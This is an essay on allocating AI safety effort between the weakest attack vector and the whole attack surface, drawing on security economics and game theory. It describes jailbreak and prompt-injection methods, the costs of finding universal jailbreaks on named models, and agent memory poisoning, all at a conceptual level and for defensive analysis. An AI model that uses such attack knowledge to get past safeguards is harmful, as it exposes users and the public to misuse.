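# Should AI safety effort target the weakest point or the whole attack surface?

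## What are the weakest point and the attack surface of an AI system?

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, forbid certain uses of them, such as getting help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. Defending against misuse means enforcing those prohibitions when people try to get round them. There are usually several ways round, and defenders have limited staff and money, so they have to choose between defending against the way that is easiest to use today (the weakest point) and defending against the whole set of ways (the attack surface). Security economists were arguing about versions of this choice long before chatbots existed.

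### Attackers and safeguards

The people who attack AI systems differ greatly in skill and patience. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past chatbot safeguards for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used similar methods for hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, adds lone actors who planned shootings and bombings with a model's help, and states that run cyberattacks. Most of the published numbers, however, come from red teams, which are groups of researchers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do.

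A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next, so they are of little use to someone with a long project. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain such as biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing done with the leading AI companies, Xander Davies compares it to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in a domain.

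Prompt injection has a different victim, the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against the user's wishes. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), a mathematical treatment of attackers and defenders, gives the example of an assistant that reads documents and uses tools on a user's behalf. One document can contain both the information the user needs and instructions meant to redirect the assistant, so an innocent request can expose the user to an attack. The attacker may want to obtain private data or make the assistant take an action the user never authorised.

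Developers rely heavily on two defences. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Developers may design a classifier for a single kind of harm, which is one reason protection is so patchy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, describes a model that took experts much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse.

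### Surface, vector and cost

The term "attack surface" comes from ordinary software. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced it informally for Windows. He listed the features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, weighted each by how likely an attack through it was, and added up the weights. With two colleagues, he identified twenty such features and compared seven versions of Windows. Manadhata and Wing (2011) formalized the idea in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*. They define the attack surface as the set of ways in which an adversary can get into a system and possibly do damage, and they weight each part by the ratio of the damage it allows to the effort it requires. They caution that a large surface means an attacker can probably use whatever flaws there are with less effort and to worse effect, not that there are many flaws.

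An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can make an AI system do what its defender forbids, and the attack surface is all the vectors open to an attacker at a given time. The surface grows over time. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a model becomes open to new attacks when it starts accepting longer conversations or gains a new tool. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that act through tools), lists entry points including prompts, stored memory, code-running tools, other agents and the software supply chain.

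The prompt alone gives attackers a very large number of options. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them, of which they tested 1,500. Defenders cannot block that many combinations one at a time, but they can hope to block an attack family, a group of attacks that work for the same reason and that the same repair could stop.

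The weakest point of an AI system is the vector that takes an attacker the least time, money or skill to exploit. How much an attacker needs varies widely between systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but the first took an expert 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July 2026, a toolkit from Timm and colleagues could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one on those systems,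 if one exists, would likely cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 is a minimum for an attacker who uses that particular toolkit, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing within weeks of the test, mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Testers can only estimate the cost of attacks they have thought of. The effort required also depends on the attacker's skill and on what is already public. The 10-minute result relied on a publicly known weakness, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop something like the second attack. Once an attack is public, though, the next person may need little more than a web search to use it.

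The weakest point also depends on what the attacker wants. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor Grok 4.5, the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that an expert had assembled against the older model no longer worked, but the other four domains had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. The least effort needed to break the same model can therefore be quite different for a hacker and a would-be poisoner.

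### An exploit and the flaw behind it

An exploit is a single input that works because of a flaw in the system. In conventional software, the flaw is fairly easy to distinguish from the exploit because it is an error, a departure from what the specification says the program should do. Manadhata and Wing call an error a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. A programmer who finds the error can often correct the faulty lines, which stops every exploit that relied on them.

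Language models seldom have faulty lines of code to correct, since data shapes them, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that their vulnerabilities are therefore often harder to identify precisely, even though they can be easy to exploit. The developer usually has only the exploit, a prompt that somebody posted or reported. Majumdar and Chavan note that blocking that prompt may leave its paraphrases working.

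In their notation, *X* is the set of attacks currently open to an attacker, *D* is the set against which the defence is effective, and *V* = *X* \ *D* is the set of attacks in *X* that are not in *D*. A patch for one exploit may add only a single member to *D*, while a repair of the flaw adds the whole family. Both appear as "fixed" in a list of closed reports, but only the repair makes *V* much smaller.

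Timm and colleagues designed their test around this gap. They expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they built a new version of each from its underlying mechanism. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 attacks from these parts, of which 385 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results show that publicly known mechanisms could still work in mid-2026 on the flagship models of two large companies, although the study did not compare attacks before and after any particular patch.

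### Five vectors

Suppose a chatbot has five attack vectors, which take 1, 3, 4, 10 and 30 hours to exploit. The average is 9.6 hours, but an attacker who is free to choose needs only 1. Böhme and Moore (2010), in their essay on the "iterated weakest link", assume such an attacker, who knows the cost of every attack, picks the cheapest, and attacks only when it is profitable. Under that last condition, someone who values the chatbot's help at less than an hour's work won't attack at all.

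Attack success rate, the most common measure of robustness, is the share of attempts in a test that get past the defence. It can fall even when the weakest point is no stronger. Suppose a tester allows five hours for each of five attack vectors and succeeds on three, which take 1, 3 and 4 hours. The rate is 60%. If the developer hardens the 3-hour and 4-hour vectors until each takes 6 hours, the rate drops to 20%, but an attacker can still get in after an hour. The rate can also stay the same when the weakest point improves. If the developer instead hardened the 1-hour vector until it took 3 hours, the rate would stay at 60%, although the fastest attack would take three times as long.

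The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that success rates for prompt injection had been declining over time. This is good news about the attacks in the tests, but a falling average does not show whether the easiest attack has become any harder to carry out.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which *p* is only 0.01 and the attacker makes 392 attempts, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. In their experiments on older open models from Meta, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of harmful requests that got through at least once in 49 attempts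 varied widely. Under some settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. This shift hardly changes the average, but it helps an attacker who keeps trying.

Varying a single method has a similar effect. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine configurations of one known attack against a small open model. The average configuration succeeded on 39.7% of requests and the best on 69%, but at least one of the variants they combined succeeded on 88%. A defender who prepares only for the best configuration therefore leaves the model exposed to a good part of the same attack family.

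Some researchers have tried to include the attacker's effort in the measure itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that the usual rate gives the same credit to an immediate success as to one that took hundreds of tries, even though each extra try gives the defender another chance to notice. Their alternative deducts points for extra tries, but only mildly, since with their chosen penalty a successful attack that used its entire allowance still scores 0.8 out of 1. The measure is also still an average over requests, so it does not identify the way in that takes the least effort.

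### Two positions

One position is that defenders should fix what attackers are exploiting. As long as the 1-hour vector is open, raising the 10-hour vector to 20 hours changes nothing for an attacker who can choose, whereas work on the 1-hour vector slows that attacker immediately. Real defenders also do not know the five numbers, and an actual attack is fairly good evidence of which one is lowest. Böhme and Moore conclude that an uncertain defender can rationally protect less at first and let attackers reveal the weak links, because later spending is then better aimed. They acknowledge that their calculation covers only the defender's private losses, which is a serious omission when the loss might be an epidemic.

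The other position is that a fix which leaves a nearby route open only redirects the attacker. If the 1-hour vector is hardened to take 20 hours, the attacker needs only 3 hours, because the next vector is still there. Moving to another vector, target or model is called displacement. The next vector may well belong to a different company. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who are refused by one model could shop around for another. On this view, defenders should harden all the nearby routes that take little time, including those that nobody has used yet. The argument depends heavily on how often attackers actually move, which is an empirical question.

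The two positions are closer than they sound, because they mostly answer different questions. One question is about order, or which vector the defender should harden first. Both sides would start with the 1-hour vector if they knew how long each vector took to exploit. The other question is about breadth, or how many vectors the defender should harden and how far. A defender who always repairs whatever attackers are using will eventually achieve breadth, but only by suffering a successful attack before each repair. This is reactive defence. Proactive defence hardens vectors before they are attacked, and its characteristic waste is money spent on routes that nobody would have tried.

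Whether it is tolerable to fix weak points one at a time depends partly on how fast a developer can repair them, which is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, report that Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right about the repairs, that is the stronger argument for breadth, because a company that cannot repair a jailbreak soon after hearing of it has more reason to close the neighbouring routes beforehand.

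## Where should effort go when every weakness is known?

A defender who knows how long every attack vector takes still has to divide a limited budget among them. The best division depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for public goods, which are goods such as flood protection that benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the efforts that go into the *n* parts of a defence, its overall strength *S* may be:

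- the sum, *S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*
- the minimum, *S* = min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule
- the maximum, *S* = max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), the best-shot rule

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. The sum applies when a wall's strength depends on the total work of its builders, the minimum when attackers will cross the wall at its lowest point, and the maximum when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

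Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, give examples from computer security. When many computers send parts of a file at once, the transfer speed depends on their total effort, so an attacker who wants to slow it down has to contend with all of them together. The security of a company network depends on the minimum effort, because an intruder who gets in through one weak password can often reach the rest. Resistance to censorship depends on the maximum effort, since a banned document stays available as long as one computer serves it.

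An AI system is only as secure as its weakest attack vector when any one vector gives the attacker what they want. But within a single vector, the attacker may have to get past both the model's own refusal and a safeguard classifier, in which case security may depend on the stronger of the two. Varian accepts that many real systems are mixtures of such cases.

Varian was mainly interested in what happens when different people look after different parts. Under the sum rule, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and everyone else contributes nothing. Under the minimum rule, nobody gains by making their part stronger than the weakest one, so the person with the least to gain relative to their costs determines how strong every part is. A developer whose text, image and tool safeguards belong to separate teams could have this problem even if most of the teams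 are excellent. If a single planner controls all the effort, Varian's best solution makes every part equally strong, even when some parts cost more to strengthen than others, because any strength above the minimum is wasted.

### Nine hours of hardening

Suppose the defender of the earlier chatbot, with its five vectors, has nine units of effort, and each unit adds one hour to one vector. Here are three ways to spend them.

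| Hours at the start | All nine on the weakest | Even spread | Levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 31.8 | 30 |
| **Minimum: 1** | **3** | **2.8** | **5.67** |

Putting everything into the 1-hour vector wastes seven of the nine units, because an attacker can still use the 3-hour vector. The even spread does slightly worse, giving 3.6 units to the 10-hour and 30-hour vectors, which an informed attacker would not have used.

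Levelling means strengthening the vector that takes the least time to exploit until it takes as long as the next quickest, then strengthening both together, and so on. Raising the 1-hour vector to 3 hours takes two units, and raising that pair to 4 hours takes two more. Splitting the remaining five units equally among all three vectors raises each to about 5.67 hours.

If *cᵢ* is the starting cost of vector *i*, the effort needed to guarantee a minimum of *m* hours is

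*B*(*m*) = Σ max(0, *m* − *cᵢ*).

Raising the minimum by one hour takes one unit of work for each vector tied at the minimum. In this example, that is one unit per hour until the minimum reaches 3 hours, two between 3 and 4, three between 4 and 10, and four after that. "Fix the weakest point" is therefore complete advice only for the first two units of work. After that, the defender has to work on two vectors at once, and soon on three, but the 10-hour and 30-hour vectors can wait.

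Suppose attackers give up if the job would take them 8 hours. Deterring them then requires 7 units on the 1-hour vector, 5 on the 3-hour vector and 4 on the 4-hour vector, or 16 in total. A defender with only 9 units cannot stop these attackers, but levelling the three vectors would make the attack take 5.67 hours instead of 1. That would turn away anyone prepared to spend only 4 or 5 hours.

Varian's model of a contest between one defender and one attacker has a similar threshold. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it is higher, the defender has to spend as much as possible and the attacker keeps pressing.

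By the same arithmetic, a larger attack surface requires more effort from this defender only where the additions are easy to exploit. If the developer gives the chatbot a tool that opens a 2-hour vector, the effort needed for full deterrence rises from 16 units to 22, but if the new vector takes 9 hours, it stays at 16.

### When the attacker can see the defences

Levelling works because the attacker looks at the finished defences and picks the best option left. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues studied such games for airport police and the air marshals who guard US flights in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009). US airlines then flew about 29,000 flights a day, far more than the marshals could cover, so the defender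 had to choose the probability of guarding each target. The attacker in the model knows these probabilities, but not where the guards are on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

One of their algorithms is a form of levelling, though they don't call it that. It starts with the target that would be most attractive if nobody guarded it, and guards that target just often enough to make it no more attractive than the next. It then guards both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third. It continues this way until the guards run out or some target is guarded all the time.

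In a simple example, one guard protects three targets that are worth 10, 6 and 2 to an attacker when unguarded and nothing when guarded. If the guard always stands at the 10-point target, the attacker goes to the 6-point target and gets 6. If the guard splits the time equally among the three, the attacker can expect about 6.67 from the 10-point target. The algorithm would guard the 10-point target 62.5% of the time and the 6-point target 37.5% of the time, which makes each of them worth 3.75. The 2-point target gets no protection because the attacker still prefers the other two. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that extra protection for a target outside this preferred group has no effect, for the same reason that extra hours on the 30-hour vector have none.

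In this version the defender equalises the attacker's expected gain across vectors, rather than hours as in the chatbot example. A vector that is quick to exploit but yields little might need no protection.

The political scientist Robert Powell studied the same problem for governments facing terrorism. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with sites that a defender must protect separately, then considers measures, such as intelligence work, that protect all of them. In *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009), he notes that a state generally commits at least some of its resources before the attacker decides where to strike, and finds that this order of moves makes the problem much simpler to solve.

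This description also fits public chatbots reasonably well. Anyone can send trial requests and see what gets through, so attackers can learn a good deal about the defences before choosing a method. The random patrols carry over less well, because a trained refusal is always in place, while a guard is not. Human reviewers who read a sample of conversations are closer to patrols, since they cover each user only some of the time.

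### When neither side sees the other's choice

Some defences stay hidden until they act. For example, a developer may monitor accounts in ways users cannot test beforehand. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, argue that a model in which attacker and defender move simultaneously suits cases where attackers must act without being sure where the defences are, or where the defender can randomly rearrange them too quickly for attackers to adapt.

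The standard model for dividing effort among known weaknesses is the Colonel Blotto game, which goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Two players divide limited resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker needs to win only one battlefield and the defender has to hold them all. The players may randomise, and they need to stay within their budgets only on average, which makes the mathematics much easier.

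Let *X* be the defender's budget, *Y* the attacker's and *n* the number of vectors. When both sides play as well as they can, the probability that the system stays secure is

- *X* / (2*nY*) if *X* is less than *nY*
- 1 − *nY* / (2*X*) if *X* is at least *nY*

With *n* vectors, the defender does exactly as well as if there were a single vector and the attacker had *n* times the budget. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 1 and there are five vectors. A defender with a budget of 5 keeps the system secure half the time, and one with a budget of 10 keeps it secure 75% of the time. If the number of vectors doubles to ten, these probabilities fall to 25% and 50%. The defender would have to double their budget to restore the original probabilities.

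Strategies like those in Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, help explain the 75%. The defender picks a random level between 0 and 4 and applies it to all five vectors, so the average total is 10. The attacker stays away half the time. Otherwise, it puts a random amount between 0 and 4 into one randomly chosen vector, so its average is 1, including the times it stays away. When the attacker attacks, each side is equally likely to have the larger number, so the attacker gets in a quarter of the time overall.

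The defender treats the vectors alike because the attacker can work out the general policy, even without seeing the current level of protection. If one vector had less protection on average, the attacker would always choose it. The attacker puts its whole budget into one vector because a second break-in gains nothing more, and splitting a small budget weakens each attempt. It chooses the vector at random so that the defender can't predict which one to protect more.

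This equal treatment is consistent with levelling, even though levelling gave the 10-hour and 30-hour vectors nothing. Paarporn and Marden's vectors all start with no protection, so levelling them means treating them alike. Because new vectors also start unprotected, each one hurts their defender, while the chatbot's defender can ignore a new vector that already takes 9 hours.

What *n* counts also matters a great deal. If each of Timm and colleagues' 100 million combinations of jailbreak parts needed its own defence, the defender's position would be hopeless. If one repair can stop a whole attack family, *n* is the number of families, which could be far smaller.

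The attacker's strategy of striking at most one target depends on the rule that the larger commitment always wins. Kovenock and Roberson prove that the attacker does this in every equilibrium of a weakest-link system under that rule. They contrast this with an earlier model by Clark and Konrad, in which luck plays a part and the attacker does best to attack every target. They also report a laboratory experiment on the two rules. When the larger commitment always won, attackers went for a single random target more than 80% of the time. When luck played a part, they still did so almost 45% of the time and attacked every target less than 30% of the time, although in theory that was the best strategy.

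Jailbreaking is closer to the game with luck, since the same prompt can fail once and work on a later try. So defenders probably shouldn't count on attackers staying with one vector, especially if software makes it easy to try many.

### Is the most vulnerable part the best buy?

Levelling always begins with the most vulnerable part. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, argue that this can be a mistake. They consider a firm deciding how much to spend protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, and judge the spending by how much it reduces expected loss. They define the information's vulnerability as the chance that an attack on it succeeds.

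They study two families of curves relating spending to that chance. In one, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With $400,000 at stake and the settings from their own example, $50,000 of protection reduces the expected loss by about $58,600 if the vulnerability is 50%, but by only about $18,500 if it is 90%. The firm should spend nothing when the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. In the other family, the best spending level keeps rising with vulnerability, so whether the firm should leave its most vulnerable information unprotected depends on which family is more accurate. Under both, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the protection.

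The argument is sound for assets that a firm can lose one at a time, since the accounts may still be worth protecting even if the customer list cannot be saved. Routes to the same forbidden help are different, because an attacker who has the easiest route does not need the others. Suppose the chatbot's 1-hour vector takes three units of effort per hour to harden, while the rest still take one. Nine units of levelling now raise the minimum to only 3.75 hours, but putting all nine into the other vectors would leave it at 1. If the 1-hour vector cannot be hardened at all, work on the other four is wasted against anyone who knows about it.

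Gordon and Loeb's reasoning is therefore more useful for choosing between separate harms than between routes to the same harm. Even then, its use for AI is limited because their model excludes catastrophic losses.

### What the calculations assume

All the chatbot calculations let the defender buy protection in arbitrarily small amounts, but actual repairs often can't be divided. Suppose that each repair costs six units and adds six hours to a single vector. A defender with nine units can afford only one repair, which leaves a minimum of 3 hours. A second repair raises the minimum to 4 hours and a third raises it to 7, so the third is worth more than either of the first two. A defender who can't afford all three might reasonably spend the money elsewhere, which is the opposite of what the chatbot calculations suggest.

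The calculations also assume that the vectors are independent, so hardening one doesn't affect the others. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn relax this assumption by letting one defensive resource work against several types of attack. A repair that does this could be more useful than its effect on the weakest point alone suggests. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may be able to combine two difficult vectors into an easier one.

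Above all, the defender has to know the five numbers. If the vector listed at 10 hours really takes 2, because somebody has published a shortcut, then an attacker needs only 2 hours after nine units of levelling, the same as after the first unit alone.

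## Should a defender who does not know the weakest point wait for attacks and then patch?

Böhme and Moore use a model they call the iterated weakest link to argue for letting attackers reveal the weak links. This strategy is worthwhile when the defender saves more by starting with fewer defenses than it loses to the attacks that follow.

### The model step by step

The defender owns an asset that *n* attack vectors threaten, and ranks the vectors by how much each should cost an attacker. The cheapest has an expected cost of *x*₁, and each later one costs a fixed step Δ more, so the expected cost of vector *i* is

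*x*₁ + (*i* − 1)Δ.

The true costs follow a bell curve around these estimates, and its spread, σ, measures the defender's uncertainty. The ranking is correct if σ is 0, but if σ is large, the vector ranked seventh may be the easiest to attack.

The game then runs in rounds. The defender chooses which vectors to protect and pays for each one every round. The attacker, who knows the true costs, attacks through the cheapest unprotected vector if doing so is profitable. The defender sees which vector the attacker used and can protect it before the next round or accept the loss. Protection closes a vector completely, unlike the gradual hardening in the chatbot calculations.

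In Böhme and Moore's example, the asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack takes $25,000. There are 25 vectors. The defender expects the cheapest to cost an attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. At those prices the eleventh vector costs $25,000, so an attacker at least breaks even on the first 11. A defender who is certain of the costs therefore buys 11 defences, if an attacker who would only break even counts as a threat. If the defender bought ten, the attacker would use the eleventh vector every round, and the money for the ten would be wasted.

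Böhme and Moore compare a defender who has to buy all defences at the start with one who can add some later. The return in their table is the loss avoided minus the security spending, as a percentage of that spending.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to buy** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with a successful attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
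| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Can add defences later** | | | | |
| Defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with a successful attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

When there is a little uncertainty, the defender who has one chance buys a twelfth defence in case the ranking is slightly wrong. As uncertainty grows, the defender gives up on defending, because a single overlooked cheap vector would let the attacker in and buying enough defences to be reasonably safe would cost more than the attacks do.

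At σ = 1, the defender who can add defences later starts with nine defences and suffers more attacks, but gets a much better return because they spend less of the money on vectors that nobody would have used. At σ = 8, this defender starts with only three. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) gives the length of the game as 25 rounds, so this defender can expect about eight successful attacks.

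However, all of these defenders start with some defences in place. At the two highest levels of uncertainty, the chance to patch later increases what the defender buys at the start, from nothing to seven defences at one level and three at the other. The model supports starting with a modest set of defences and making repairs later, rather than leaving a system open until somebody attacks it.

### Why a smaller start can pay

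A smaller example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a system has two attack vectors, but only one is easy enough to be worth attacking, and the defender doesn't know which. Protecting a vector costs the defender 10 per round, and a successful attack costs the defender 25.

If there is only one round, the defender should protect both vectors, which costs 20. Protecting one at random costs 10 plus an even chance of losing 25, or 22.5 on average, and protecting neither costs 25.

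Over ten rounds, protecting both vectors costs 200. A defender who protects one at random chooses correctly half the time and pays 100. The other half of the time, the attacker gets in once, the defender moves the protection to the correct vector, and the total is 125. Starting with one defence is now much cheaper, at 112.5 on average, because the defender suffers at most one breach in the ten rounds.

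The case for waiting depends on being able to switch cheaply. If moving the protection had a one-off cost of more than 175, the defender would do better to protect both vectors from the beginning. In a game of only two rounds, the threshold falls to 15, because the defender has less time to benefit from what the first attack revealed. In Böhme and Moore's full model, the cost of changing defences likewise raises the initial investment at moderate levels of uncertainty. Protecting both vectors is also better over ten rounds if switching is free but a successful attack costs more than 200.

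A defender can also pay to reduce the uncertainty before anyone attacks. Heitzenrater and colleagues add pre-release design reviews and security tests to the model, and assume that reviews are 60% effective and tests 30%. Both improve the defender's ranking of the vectors and make the vectors harder to exploit by increasing the step Δ, which is set to the square root of 1 + 0.6 × (reviews) + 0.3 × (tests). With eight reviews and 24 tests, Δ rises from 1 to about 3.6. The first four vectors then cost an attacker roughly 15, 18.6, 22.2 and 25.8, so only three are worth using, and the best number of defences at release falls from 11 to 3.

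They assume that developers correctly fix every flaw they find. This is optimistic for language models, whose developers often know that an exploit works without knowing the flaw behind it. Still, testing before release gives defenders some of the information they would get by waiting for attacks, without anyone being harmed.

### Four conditions for waiting

Heitzenrater and colleagues restate the conditions under which the original model makes it rational to invest too little at first:

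- the defender can invest after an attack;
- the defender is uncertain which vectors are easier for the attacker;
- successful attacks are not catastrophic;
- changing the defences costs relatively little.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually react to attacks, because it can examine past conversations and change a safeguard classifier without asking users to install anything. In June 2026, after a researcher shared apparent evidence of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage. SecurityWeek reported that the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. A company can also withdraw a hosted model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June because of a US export-control order and restored access on 1 July.

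Patching after an attack still depends on noticing it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that were updated using a few examples of a jailbreak, and the tests included variants that were not among those examples. The experiments assumed that a company could identify harmful answers after sending them, but not while the model was producing them. If nobody identifies the harmful answers later either, there are no examples to use for the update.

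Upgrades take little engineering work, but they may inconvenience users. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, which makes them more likely to catch harmful requests but also more likely to block harmless ones. If every attack leads to a wider margin, the classifiers will block more harmless requests with each patch.

The company is uncertain about which vectors are easiest, but it could avoid some of that uncertainty. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme. Eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. A developer could have learned about those eleven by paying for reports, so the case for waiting is much weaker for attacks like these than for attacks nobody has thought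 of.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the attacker wants. A company can survive many users getting insults or pirated lyrics from its model, but helping someone with a biological weapon even once could be catastrophic.

An agent that can read email or move money gives attackers more to gain, and the user usually bears the loss. Defenders can still respond after a failure here too. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns from its own failures. After the agent finishes a task, a separate call to a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a general rule about what to check and how to respond, then retrieves that rule when a similar task comes up. This does not require retraining the agent.

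Starting with no rules, the defence reduced the success rate of prompt injections in one benchmark from 49% to 0.42% on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The best of the other defences tested allowed 3.7% to succeed. The defence learned only from attacks that got through, so a rate that low means that learning from a few successful attacks was enough to stop most of the rest. The injections in that benchmark must therefore have had much in common, which may not be true of those an agent meets in use.

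Le and colleagues also ran jailbreak attacks that revise their prompts in response to the defended agent. The success rate of one such attack on DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 50% to 7.8%, compared with 35.2% under the best alternative defence. On Kimi K3, which resisted the attack better to begin with, it fell from 28.1% to 10.5%, compared with 13.9% under the best alternative. Upgrading an agent's defences can evidently take few resources, but the benefit over a fixed defence varies a lot between models.

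The judge in these experiments was the same base model as the agent, so an attack that fools one might also fool the other. Le and colleagues also warn that a memory that accepts new entries without restriction is another target for attackers, who can plant bad lessons that persist across sessions.

The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to assess when the system is an AI agent. A stolen password or an irreversible payment may be a disaster for one user but a minor loss for the company. The company can then rationally treat the attack as a way to learn what to patch, even though the patch does little for the user who was harmed.

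When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot change those copies or see attacks on them. It can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. The first condition therefore fails, so the others hardly matter.

This developer is like Böhme and Moore's defender who has only one chance to buy defences. When that defender is very uncertain, no set of defences it can afford is worth buying. For the developer, that means either accepting that attackers will succeed or keeping the weights private. Testing before release is worth more here than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot apply what it learns afterwards to copies already in circulation.

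### Learning from attacks with a guarantee

Böhme and Moore's defender starts with a list of the vectors. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) consider a defender who discovers each vector only when someone uses it. They prove that this defender can eventually do almost as well as one who knew everything from the start but had to commit to a fixed plan.

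The defender has a fixed budget *B* to divide among the vectors. Spending on a vector proportionally raises the attacker's cost of using it, and the cost rises faster for vectors that are easier to defend. After each attack, the defender multiplies the weight of every vector the attacker used by some factor, then rescales all the weights so that total spending stays at *B*. This gradually moves money from vectors that attackers ignore to those they use often.

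The gradual adjustment is important. Suppose an attacker alternates between two equally easy vectors. A defender who moves the whole budget to the vector used last will always be guarding the wrong one, so the attacker never faces any defense. If the defender splits the budget evenly instead, every attack faces half of it. Barth and colleagues advise security managers to consider all past attacks, giving older ones exponentially less weight, and not to overreact to the latest.

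They measure the result by regret, which here is how much more profit the attacker makes on average than against the best fixed plan. That plan may be chosen in hindsight, with full knowledge of the attacks. If there are *N* vectors and *T* attacks, the regret is at most

*B*√(ln *N* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *N* + *u*) / *T*,

where *u* is the average amount that one unit of spending adds to the attacker's cost. Both terms shrink towards zero as attacks accumulate.

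Suppose five vectors start with no protection, and the defender has a budget of nine units, each of which adds one hour of attacker time. A fixed plan that splits the budget equally makes every attack take 1.8 hours. After 100 attacks, the bound on regret is about 1.04 hours per attack, so the learning defender makes attackers spend at least 0.76 hours on average. After 1,000 attacks, the bound falls to 0.28 hours and the guaranteed average rises to about 1.52.

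The number of vectors has little effect on how fast the defender learns. With 100 million vectors instead of five, it takes about 1,000 attacks rather than 100 to bring the bound down to 1.04 hours. But low regret means only that the defender has done nearly as well as a fixed plan could, and a fixed plan can be much worse with 100 million vectors, since nine hours spread over that many protects practically nothing.

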